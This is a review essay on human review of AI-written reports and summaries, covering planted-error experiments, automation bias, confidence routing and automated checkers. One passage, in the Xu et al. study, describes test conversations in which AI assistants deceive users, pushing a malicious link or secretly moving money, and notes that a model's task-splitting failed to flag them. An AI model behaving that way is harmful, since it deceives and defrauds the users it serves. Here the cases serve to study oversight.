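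The doctor-first model can reverse the usual division of work, in which the AI does the routine analysis and the expert makes the judgement. Carey describes one promising use, in which a radiologist records detailed findings and the AI condenses them into a short conclusion with diagnoses and treatment recommendations. Someone still has to validate that conclusion, even though the expert worked first.

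The editorial mainly presents evidence that assistance can fail, which does not show that separation works. Assistance sometimes succeeds. In a study reported in the 2026 review, 61 readers assessed 360 prostate scans. With AI assistance, they correctly identified 96.8% of the significant cancers, up from 94.3%, and raised fewer false alarms. Rajpurkar and Topol called for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and later outcomes. Rajpurkar co-founded a radiology AI company, so he has a commercial interest in how hospitals use such systems.

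### The case for revising together

The rival view is that a person and a model should pass the same text back and forth. The main argument for it is that people often don't know exactly what they want from a report until they see some of it. Gyarmati, Moritz and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Composable Agentic System for Automated Visual Data Reporting* that a technically flawless system may still perform the wrong task, because the user's intention was unclear at the start and changed as findings emerged. Such changes are awkward to accommodate when each step has already been assigned to a person or a model.

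One system turns a dataset into a report with charts. The model produces a complete first analysis, which an expert then supervises and refines. Each finding comes with its own data and code, so the expert can repair one part without regenerating the rest. In an early report, one chart divided research papers by a label that hardly varied. An analyst could trace the weak chart to the tool that had suggested the label, then add a rule against such suggestions, which would also improve later reports.

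This is only partly joint revision, because the model still writes the whole first version. The system also divides the work internally, with ordinary code computing the statistics and choosing the chart type. Gyarmati and colleagues tried it on eight datasets but reported no study of whether it helped analysts produce better reports.

In joint revision, the model can also introduce errors into prose the expert has already checked, for example by changing a number in the third round while shortening a paragraph checked in the first. If the expert then reads only the sentences that prompted the last request, the error stays. The software could mark every statement that changed after approval, or the expert could check the full final version; either rule brings back a fixed role at the end of the work.

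In radiology, the two views are fairly close. The 2026 review describes the prevailing professional view of AI as a partner that assists the radiologist, but it also says that such partnerships depend on clearly defined roles and that poorly specified interaction can undermine them. The disagreement is over how much of the task people can define in advance. Fixed steps suit a discharge summary because it has a known reader and a familiar purpose. A protocol for a first look at unfamiliar data should let the expert change the question, since more remains to be discovered during the work.

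### An automated checker before the reviewer

An organisation can also have software examine a report before a person does. In security operations centres, analysts investigate alerts about possible cyberattacks and report on them to managers and clients. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (Okada, Oba and Yanai, 2026) presents MESSALA, a checker for these reports. Its checklist is based on 13 published guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. One item on the checklist is whether a report that attributes an alert to routine operations explains why.

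The checker works in three steps. A model scores the report on each question after a simple reading. It then breaks each question into specific points to assess, such as whether the time of the suspicious traffic matches the maintenance notice. It combines the two assessments into a score out of five and a comment. A reviewer can use the comments to decide what to send back.

Okada and colleagues compared the scores with experts' ratings on 50 reports, ten of which a model had written for the study. The correlation was between 0.60 and 0.66 with three OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0.38 with Gemma 3, a small Google model. Simply asking GPT-4.1 mini, one of the OpenAI models, to apply the checklist worked almost as well as the longer procedure (0.65 against 0.66). But the simple request produced scores that were too high, and the longer procedure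 reduced the typical error from 1.24 points to 0.89.

The team also planted weaknesses in 44 good reports, for example by removing the reasons for a conclusion. MESSALA's comments identified the weakness clearly in 29 reports, partly in nine and not at all in six. The corresponding counts for the plain request were 16, 15 and 13. Okada and colleagues give MESSALA's detection rate as 86%, which includes the partial matches; without them, it is 66%. They judged the matches themselves, using criteria agreed in advance.

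These were mostly gaps in reasoning and context, not false facts. The checker checks only the finished report, not the logs behind it, so it can detect a missing explanation but can't verify one that is given. If an analyst or a model invented a maintenance visit and described it in detail, the report could still score well. A reviewer who relied on the checker would then miss an error that validation against the sources should catch.

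Three experienced practitioners rated MESSALA's comments as much more specific than those from the plain request (4.67 against 2.67 out of 5), but slightly less accurate (3.67 against 4.00). One said MESSALA sometimes overemphasised minor issues. A long list of small complaints could draw a reviewer's attention away from a serious one, and a short list might suggest that the report needs little checking. The study did not test either effect.

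### An automated checker instead of the reviewer

MESSALA needed about three minutes and four cents for a typical report, while a manager's feedback takes more than half an hour. An organisation may therefore want to drop the human check. *Medical Report Summarisation*, a case study by the AI Verify Foundation, a Singapore organisation that promotes AI testing, reports that Changi General Hospital in Singapore wanted to use summaries of colonoscopy and tissue reports on a large scale without manual verification.

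A version of Anthropic's Claude extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of the polyps (growths in the bowel), and uses American guidelines to recommend when the patient should return. Software then scores the summary. The hospital doubted that its existing scoring method reflected expert judgement, so it worked with SoftServe, a consulting company, on a stricter test.

Experts supplied the correct answers for about 100 past reports. SoftServe's program compared each extracted fact and each recommendation with those answers. It also applied the guidelines as fixed rules to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts. The hospital and SoftServe kept the accuracy figures confidential, but the case study describes some of what they learned.

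Sometimes the recommendation was right although a fact was wrong, which can happen when different facts lead to the same advice. Suppose patients should return early if they have many polyps or one large polyp. If a patient has many polyps, a model that misreads their size but counts them correctly will still give the right date. Checking only the recommendation would miss this mistake, and the same misreading could produce the wrong date for a patient with a single polyp. The fixed rules also had faults because the programmers had left out some unusual cases.

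A hundred reports are also too few to justify removing the reviewer. Even if the model had made no mistakes, its true error rate could plausibly be 3%, because at that rate it would still get all 100 right about 5% of the time. According to the case study itself, 100 documents can't capture the variety of real reports.

The project was meant to avoid manual verification, but its team concluded after the pilot that it was "imperative" to keep an expert involved, both while such a system is being introduced and afterwards. To make checking quicker, the case study suggests sending low-confidence facts to a person and showing the passage from which the model took each fact. A reviewer could then compare a polyp's recorded size with the original words.

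### How the designs compare

| Protocol | Who acts first | What the second party sees | Who can stop the work | Where an error can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model drafts, expert edits | Model | The draft, plus any sources the expert opens | Expert | Plausible false statements and missing facts |
| Stage gates | Model, up to the first gate | The proposal at each gate | User, at the gates | Between gates, or where the user can't judge the proposal |
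| Only code produces numbers | Model, by choosing the analysis | A report with computed figures | Software stops incomplete reports; people decide what to do | Correct numbers that answer the wrong question |
| Expert first, model checks | Expert | The expert's conclusion and the sources | Expert or arbitrator | Errors that both miss, and alerts that the expert ignores |
| Case allocation | Model that sorts the cases | Only the cases passed on | Expert, in those cases | Cases that the model wrongly clears |
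| Joint revision | Either | The shared text | Expert | Changes made after the expert's last full check |
| Automated checker, then reviewer | Writer of the report | The report and the checker's comments | Reviewer | False facts with convincing explanations |
| Automated checker alone | Model | The model's output | Software, if it has a pass mark | Cases that the rules don't cover |

An organisation can use more than one of these protocols. Rajpurkar suggested that a trauma centre might have the AI review chest X-rays first overnight, but have doctors read them first when teaching trainees. Staff would have to know which protocol applied to interpret the absence of an alert. It means the software found no disagreement with the doctor's report if a doctor read the image first, but it may mean that no doctor has looked at the image if the software screened it first.

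## Experiments with errors planted in drafts

Most of these protocols rely on a person to find the errors in a draft. It is hard to measure how well people do this with real drafts, because researchers cannot count the errors that everyone misses. Some researchers therefore plant errors in the drafts themselves.

### How the method works

The experimenter puts known errors into some drafts in a set, for example by changing a dose or deleting a warning. Reviewers edit the whole set as they would at work, and the experimenter then checks whether each planted error is still there. If 20 reviewers each receive four errors and together correct 40 of the 80, the detection rate is 50%.

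This method measures how many planted errors reviewers correct, which can differ from how many they notice. A reviewer who notices a wrong dose but forgets to change it is counted as missing it, and one who deletes a clumsy paragraph may remove an error without noticing it.

### Physicians checking replies to patients

Biro and colleagues used this method with 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area and published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. Each physician reviewed 18 AI-generated replies to invented patient messages. The task was much like reviewing a summary, since the physicians read a fluent text and changed whatever they thought was wrong before sending it.

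Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts that contained errors. One misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's illness as a stomach bug, although the symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

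Each of the four errors got past 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians, according to Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that the average physician missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one physician corrected all four.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least one physician in five must have edited the draft but missed the error. A hospital that monitored its reviewers by counting their edits would therefore mistake some of these failures for careful review.

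In a survey after the task, 90% of the physicians nevertheless called the drafts trustworthy, and 75% called them safe to use. At least 14 of the 15 who called them safe had just sent a patient a reply with an error in it, so reviewers' satisfaction is poor evidence that their review works.

The detection rate may not apply to summaries. A reviewer can check most statements in a summary against its sources, but these physicians had no document stating that the child had ketoacidosis and had to recognise it from the symptoms. All of them also worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have missed the same diagnosis when writing their own reply. The estimate is also imprecise, since five of the 20 physicians caught the ketoacidosis error, which is compatible with a true detection rate between about 9% and 49%.

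### From a small radiology pilot to later measurements

An earlier experiment gave a more reassuring result. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), one radiologist and two trainees reported on 20 chest scans. For some scans, they edited a standard template that described a normal chest. For others, they edited a draft that GPT-4 had made by adding findings from the original report to that template. In half the cases, the draft also contained one to three planted errors, such as a false or missing finding.

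An experienced radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports and found 0.27 per report with the drafts and 0.38 with the template. The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the drafts.

Acosta and colleagues counted the errors left in the final reports, so their figures don't show how many of the planted errors the readers caught. They found about eight errors in 30 reports written with drafts and 11 in 29 written without. By a rough calculation, these counts are consistent with anything from 70% fewer errors with drafts to 75% more, so the pilot could not have ruled out serious harm. Four of its seven authors, including Rajpurkar, worked part-time for his radiology AI company.

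The software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, correct or not, so it would have drawn a reader's eye to an invented nodule but not to a real one that the draft had left out.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which tests how well models find omissions in AI-written clinical notes, also cites published figures for people. In a related 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, 12 radiologists found an average of 61.8% of missing words, with individual results ranging from 42% to 92%. A reader could notice these gaps from the text alone, so they are easier to find than a missing fact that leaves the text reading smoothly.

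The most relevant figure for summaries comes from Bedi and colleagues, also in 2026, who found that clinicians with the source document beside them caught 50.4% of the omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* treats this as an optimistic upper bound. In another test, two physicians judged whether whole documents contained a false statement and were right 81% and 69% of the time. These two figures are not detection rates, because a reviewer can also be right by guessing or by correctly saying that a document contains no false statement.

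Reviewers who have the source may therefore find more than the one-third of errors that reviewers caught in Biro and colleagues' study. But the studies used different documents and errors, so access to the source is only one possible reason for the difference in results.

### Omissions and false statements

The physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the false statements, although omissions might seem easier to miss. The comparison used only four drafts, and the two omissions were warnings that a physician might be expected to notice were missing.

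*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted eight kinds of fault in clinical work and asked models to judge the results. The models scored 0.83 to 0.93 at telling faulty versions from correct ones when the fault was a wrong dose, unit, code or patient identifier, but 0.45 to 0.74 when it was a missing step or a misuse of clinical evidence.

However, the lowest score, 0.45, was for clinical values that the text reported incorrectly, even though the judges could see the full record of the work. A summary that misquotes a laboratory result contains this kind of error. An organisation that uses a model to screen drafts should therefore test it on misquoted values as well as on omissions. This finding may not apply to people, who may overlook a missing step for quite different reasons.

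### Experience and AI training

If reviewers miss errors because they trust the model too much, experience in their own field might protect them. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

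When given a wrong suggestion, the least experienced radiologists rated only 19.8% of mammograms correctly, down from 79.7%. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Teaching reviewers how models fail is another possible protection. Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues examined this in a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participating physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. In the trial, they made diagnoses rather than reviewing a document.

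Forty-four physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Three assessors, who did not know which group a physician was in, scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis.

The physicians with faulty advice scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those with sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This is an average over all six cases, including three where both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the physicians with faulty advice scored about 28 points lower on the other three.

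So training did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without advice, which makes the 14 points hard to interpret. Suppose a physician would score 75% alone and 85% with good advice. A physician who recognised faulty advice and ignored it would score 75%, ten points below the comparison group, without over-relying on the advice. Some of the measured loss could therefore come from the lack of good advice. The trial's conclusion that automation bias caused the loss is plausible, but the design can't separate the two explanations.

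### Warning the reviewer about doubtful cases

In their second trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested behavioural nudges as a way to reduce over-reliance on AI. *Behavioural nudges* are small changes to how people receive information that steer their choices without restricting them. According to *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in using AI again assessed six cases, this time with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors that had been planted deliberately.

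Half the physicians received a nudge that combined a general statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark with a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating beside each recommendation. The software calculated each rating by averaging scores from three language models of different families.

Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They received both parts together, so the result doesn't show which one helped. The traffic light gave them the combined opinion of three other models on each case, and the benefit may have come largely from this extra information. If so, an organisation could not get the same result with a general warning that AI can make mistakes.

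The method may have made the traffic light look better than it would be in practice. Qazi's team chose the errors, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. When a model makes its own mistake, other models may make it too, and the light would then be green. An organisation would need to test such a warning on errors its model had actually made. It would also need to check the passages marked green, since a reviewer may read them less carefully.

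### Whether people try less when the AI is better

Biro and colleagues suggested that physicians missed errors partly because most of the drafts were good. Their experiment could not test this, because every physician received the same mixture of good and faulty drafts. Dell'Acqua varied the quality of the AI in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, but the task was screening job applicants and the AI was a conventional prediction program.

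In his theory, a better AI can lead to worse decisions because checking takes effort. Suppose that checking a recommendation always reveals the right answer, and that a person minds the effort as much as a 10% chance of being wrong. If the AI is 85% certain, the chance of error is 15%, so the person checks and the final decision is always right. If a better AI is 92% certain, the chance of error is only 8%, so the person accepts the recommendation unchecked and the final decision is right 92% of the time.

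To test the theory, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters and asked each to pick out the applicants with strong mathematical ability from 44 applications. He knew the applicants' test scores, so he could check whether each decision was right. The recruiters worked without AI or with one of three versions, and those with AI read in their instructions how accurate their version was. The first 12 applications were for practice. The table shows estimates for the remaining 32, adjusted for differences between the recruiters.

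| | No AI | AI right about 75% of the time | AI right about 85% of the time | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, who took almost as long as recruiters with no AI. So the weaker AI made people work longer, but there is little sign that the better one made them work less than they would have alone. Dell'Acqua also measured effort by how often recruiters clicked to open more information, which did not clearly differ between the groups.

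The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The difference in correct decisions, 75.4% against 74.4%, could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the weaker AI did better on a ten-point measure that also took their confidence into account, but that result was only borderline statistically significant.

In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), Jason Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. He also points out that the recruiters' instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentage. Recruiters read that the better AI had made "a few mistakes" and the weaker one "some mistakes", which may have affected how hard they worked.

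Collins points out that the better AI was right about 85% of the time by itself, but only 74.4% of decisions were right after recruiters had reviewed its recommendations. For every 100 applications, the recruiters introduced about 11 more errors than they corrected, which is the case in the residual-error formula where review does more harm than good. He recommends removing people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

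That advice does not transfer directly to summaries. Recruiters had no reliable way to judge mathematical ability from a CV, and alone they were right only 72.3% of the time. Dell'Acqua assumes that checking reveals the right answer, which is truer of a reviewer who has the sources than of his own recruiters. If reviewers save effort as his theory predicts, a better model could lead them to skip checks that would have revealed the right answer.

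### How closely planted errors resemble real ones

A common objection to these experiments is that the planted errors are too frequent. Qazi's group put errors in half the cases for the physicians who received faulty advice. People who keep finding mistakes may become more alert than they would be at work, which would make the detection rate look too high. The objection applies less to Biro and colleagues, who put errors in four of 18 drafts (22%).

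Some software in daily use seems to have a similar error rate. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) examined notes from three AI scribes, programs that draft a clinical note from a consultation. About a quarter of the notes contained an error, not counting the invented identities and dates that a link to the patient's record would have prevented.

Such counts depend heavily on the method. Fox and colleagues began with 13,678 possible errors, and 5,898 remained after they removed the unimportant ones. Two AI models then tried to refute each of these, and 618 remained unrefuted. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in this count but 54% to 86% in other published audits. Experimenters therefore have no settled figure for planting a realistic mixture of errors.

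Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. A person who changes a dose may choose an implausible number, while a model's wrong number may fit the rest of the text. But an experimenter who wants a difficult test may choose subtler errors than the model usually makes. An organisation can reduce this uncertainty by collecting its own model's errors and putting them back into corrected drafts.

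Participants in a simulation also know that missing an error won't harm a patient, so they may read less carefully than they would at work, which would lower the detection rate. But they may also have fewer interruptions, or look harder for mistakes because they know they are being studied, which would raise it. Nobody has shown which effect is larger, so the one-third detection rate for replies to patients could be higher or lower than the rate in ordinary practice.

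Finally, a detection rate covers only the planted errors, so it leaves out any errors that reviewers introduce by changing correct statements. Acosta and colleagues' method includes these, because an independent specialist reads the finished report and counts every significant error. An experiment could use both measures by planting errors and then having a specialist assess the whole report.

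## Experiments on what reviewers see and which statements they check

The physicians who checked replies to patients received whole drafts and missed, on average, about two thirds of the faulty ones. An organisation might catch more errors by choosing which statements reviewers check and what they see while checking. Researchers have tested both choices, but mostly on crowd workers judging single sentences or questions, not on specialists reviewing whole summaries.

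### Sending doubtful sentences to people

The most detailed experiment comes from Google DeepMind. In October 2025, Jain and colleagues reported applying confidence-based routing to 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence might state that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three people trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the team treated the majority label as correct.

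The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, which the team had trained on demonstrations by people. It worked in five steps:

1. It broke the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It selected word-for-word quotations from the search results.
4. It explained whether the quotations bore out each claim.
5. It gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence, which counted as accurate only if every claim did.

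The human raters were 475 crowd workers from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. The team had screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts, and they were not experts in the subjects of the sentences. Working with the web but without the AI, single raters were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI. Each sentence had five or six human ratings on average, and a majority vote among them was right 80.6% of the time. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for this vote, which is still below the AI.)

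The team then accepted the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human vote for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. These figures are enough to rebuild the combined result:

| AI's confidence | Sentences | Right with the AI alone | Right with routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 1,513 | about 1,513 |
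| 0.62 or lower | 280 | about 169 | about 200 |
| All | 1,918 | about 1,682 (87.7%) | about 1,713 (89.3%) |

Routing therefore gained about 30 sentences, or 1.6 percentage points, which is complementarity on a small scale.

The AI made about 236 errors. About 111 of them (47%) were in the 280 doubtful sentences, which made up 15% of the total and were the only ones people saw. The other 125 errors were in sentences where the AI was confident, so even flawless human raters could have raised the combined accuracy only to about 93.5%.

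The team chose the cut-off of 0.62 because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, and they acknowledge that they had no separate set for choosing it. The gain would probably be a little smaller on new sentences. But a range of cut-offs below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the result does not depend on using exactly 0.62.

### Ten ways of showing the AI's work

The AI was less accurate than people on the doubtful sentences, so its help could easily have made raters less accurate. To test this, Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help. Eight saw different parts of the AI's output, which could include the search results, the quotations it selected as evidence, and its reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw a "debate", in which one output argued that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

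The table gives the accuracy of single raters on the 280 doubtful sentences. "No clear change" means the difference from the group without help could easily be due to chance.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
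| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Worse |
| Overall verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Overall verdict only | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

(The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row. The two remaining displays had much the same effects as the verdict alone.)

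Only the search results with quoted evidence raised accuracy overall. They improved it when the AI was right and didn't reduce it when the AI was wrong. One likely reason is that when the AI finds the right passage but misreads it, a rater who sees only the passage can still read it correctly.

Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdicts tended to follow them. They gained about 15 points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. If that share is *p*, the gain is *g* and the loss is *l*, the overall change in accuracy is

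*pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*.

On the doubtful sentences, *p* was only 0.605, so most of the gain disappeared, leaving about two points. If the same gains and losses applied to all 1,918 sentences, where *p* was 0.877, the display with reasoning and verdicts would add about 11 points and the evidence alone about seven. The effects might not carry over exactly, but the team found that some fuller displays worked better than evidence alone where the AI was more confident. An organisation that tests displays on ordinary drafts and then uses one only for doubtful statements could therefore pick the wrong one.

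Raters over-relied on the AI despite several on-screen warnings that its output could mislead them and a label on each verdict describing it as a prediction that could be incorrect. In a separate test, the team offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay to raters who were right at least 80% of the time, but those who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did much worse when the AI was wrong. Raters also took longer per sentence with every kind of help than without it, and longest with the search results alone.

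The evidence that verdicts can mislead is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. For the two displays that combined reasoning with verdicts, the harm on sentences the AI got wrong was very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). The overall benefit of quoted evidence had a p-value of 0.023, which would be low enough for a single comparison, but the team compared nine displays with the same baseline, and a standard correction for this would require a value below about 0.006.

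### What practice changed

The team repeated the evidence-display condition with 264 people to get enough ratings per sentence for majority voting. Single raters were right on 75.1% of the doubtful sentences, and majority votes were right on 84.5%. Combining these majority votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy, the best result in the study.

Much of that improvement depends on having several people check the same sentence. If one rater with 75.1% accuracy checked each doubtful sentence, the combined accuracy would be about 89.8%. An organisation that gives each draft to one reviewer should expect accuracy closer to 89.8%.

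The two-point increase also mixes the effect of the evidence with the effect of practice, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. The 89.3% came from the first group of raters, but the team opened the later experiment to everyone who had taken part before.

In the final wave of experiments, raters from the same pool, now more practised, were right on 74.1% of the doubtful sentences without help, up from 67.3% earlier. Quoted evidence no longer made a clear difference. The fullest display, which showed evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, reduced their accuracy to 70.0%. After routing, with majority votes, the combined accuracy was 90.3% without help, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the fullest display.

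Routing thus still helped after raters had practised, but showing them evidence no longer did. The study did not test experts or long records. Expert reviewers may resemble the practised raters, who gained little from the AI's quotations and could do worse when shown its conclusions. Or they may gain more from the quotations than those raters did, because finding the right passage in a thousand-page record is harder than finding a common fact on the web.

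The harm from the fullest display seems to conflict with Qazi's trial, in which physicians did better with traffic-light warnings. But those warnings drew on three other models, whereas the DeepMind raters saw the AI's confidence in its own verdict, which was always low on the doubtful sentences. From that, raters could infer that a sentence was hard, but not which way the AI had gone wrong.

### When confidence does not find the errors

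*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) found that the model's low confidence mostly failed to lead people to the cases where they could do better. The study tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on questions from nine existing collections, covering specialist science, fact-finding, reading long texts, logic puzzles and spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI assistant. Rishub Jain, who co-led the DeepMind study, also directed this one, and the participants were again crowd workers from Prolific.

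The team dropped one collection because the model already answered 98.3% of its questions correctly. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set the routing rules and 952 questions to test them, which avoids the DeepMind study's problem with the cut-off. On the test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, the human majority 49.9%, and the best routing rule 69.3%.

That gain of 0.4 points is about four questions out of 952. The team estimated that a study of this size had only a 5.4% chance of detecting so small an effect, so the true gain could well be zero.

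A perfect routing rule would have raised accuracy further, to about 77.8%, because the human majority was right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions. The model's confidence did not identify those questions, because it was often as high for wrong answers as for right ones. On the deception questions, the team tried 39 ways of calculating confidence from the model's answers, and none separated right answers from wrong ones much better than chance. They point out that recalibrating the scores cannot fix this, because the scores contain no signal to recalibrate.

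Several differences probably explain the contrast with the DeepMind result. The DeepMind team trained its AI rater for a single task, and the rater's confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well. The team's human raters also came much closer to the AI's overall accuracy than the participants here. Before adopting routing, an organisation can check both conditions by having experts review a random sample of statements, including some where the model was confident. If the experts find errors as often in the confident statements as in the doubtful ones, the confidence score is no use for choosing what to review.

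The kind of item might be a better signal for deciding whether to send it to a person or the model. In one collection of fact-finding questions, people beat the model on 12 questions, all of which needed a single search. The model did better on questions that required chaining several facts together, such as who won the presidential election in the year a certain politician was born. In conversations where an AI assistant had a hidden aim, people noticed attempts to extract personal information, while the model noticed suspicious links. Xu and colleagues found these patterns by reading the answers afterwards, so a rule based on them would need testing on new questions.

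### Showing the model's two best answers

The same study tested two kinds of help on questions where the model was least confident. In one, participants saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On the 122 test questions where the model was least confident, individual participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

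Participants improved by 17.4 points on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly, which accounted for about two thirds of the gain. They improved by 5.3 points on the 76 questions it got wrong, an improvement that could be due to chance. When the model was wrong, participants adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance. But participants in this study did no worse on the AI's errors than people without help, whereas raters in the DeepMind study who saw reasoning and verdicts did. A second answer may help people when the first is wrong, but the study can't show this because it had no group that saw only one answer. In some of the puzzles and science questions, participants settled on the first answer even though the second was correct.

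The questions about long stories were the most like checking a summary. With the two suggestions, the majority of participants answered nine of 16 correctly, compared with six without them. The suggestions seem to have given participants hypotheses to look for in the text and so reduced how much they had to read. The model alone answered ten correctly, so even here the participants did not improve on its result.

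### What happened when the model split the work

The second kind of help resembles a division of roles. GPT-5-mini broke each question into smaller tasks, nearly nine on average, then answered each one and rated its own confidence. If its confidence was below 0.8, a person had to answer that task. The model then combined all the answers into one. People handled about a fifth of the tasks.

The introduction to the paper states that this method improved people's accuracy on the low-confidence questions, but the paper's own results show a lower score overall. By majority vote, the split procedure got 29.5% of the 122 questions right, compared with 35.2% for people without help and 37.7% for the model alone. The average hides large differences between types of question:

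| Type of question | Questions | People without help | Split between model and people | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-finding | 20 | 9 right | 11 right | 6 right |
| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Logic and language puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Specialist science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Deceptive assistants | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |

The fact-finding questions suit this method because they consist of separate look-ups. To find a politician who joined a council in the same year as two other events, a person can look up one date while the model supplies another. People answered nearly half of these tasks. The combined result beat both people and the model, but it beat people by only two questions, so the evidence is slight. On long stories, people answered almost none of the tasks and the combined result was the same as the model's,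 although the improvement looks larger there.

The failures on deception are more informative. In one conversation, an AI tutor discussed gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten tasks about weeds, plants for ground cover and keeping cats away. None of the tasks was to check whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, which was the actual question. In another conversation, an assistant secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 tasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. Its confidence was high on all 14, so none was shown to a person.

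Failures on specialist science questions had a partly different cause. Some chemistry questions required several kinds of evidence, and crowd workers lacked the knowledge to supply what was missing. On other questions, the model answered every part with a confidence of at least 0.9 and without human help, but was wrong.

Checking a technical summary statement by statement carries the same risk. A reviewer might confirm each line of a discharge summary and never consider whether the summary as a whole wrongly suggests that the patient can manage alone at home. Checking individual statements therefore works for questions such as "Does the source give this dose?", but someone must still read the whole draft with its purpose in mind.

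The result is weaker evidence against dividing roles in general, because the model decided how to split the work. A hospital can have people decide this before drafting begins and reserve the question about the whole summary for the expert. Xu and colleagues suggest a similar fix but have not yet tested it. The instructions for splitting the work would depend on the type of question and, for deception, would require tasks about the assistant's behaviour.

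### Linking statements to testimony

Some designers build statement checking into the reviewer's screen. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026) describe one such prototype for lawyers in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*. A deposition is a word-for-word record of what a witness says under oath before a trial. The nine transcripts in the prototype average about 3,760 lines, so a lawyer can't quickly reread one to check a summary.

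The prototype starts with short factual statements that make sense on their own, which computer scientists call nuggets. A model extracts them from the transcript and attaches the page and line numbers of the supporting testimony. It then compares the summary with this list and scores each nugget 2 if the summary contains it fully, 1 if partly and 0 if not at all.

The prototype also checks each citation in the summary for accuracy, coverage and sufficiency. In one example, a summary stated that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited testimony gave the amount but did not specify that the policy was life insurance. The prototype therefore rated the citation accurate and covered but insufficient, a problem that a reviewer checking only the amount would have missed.

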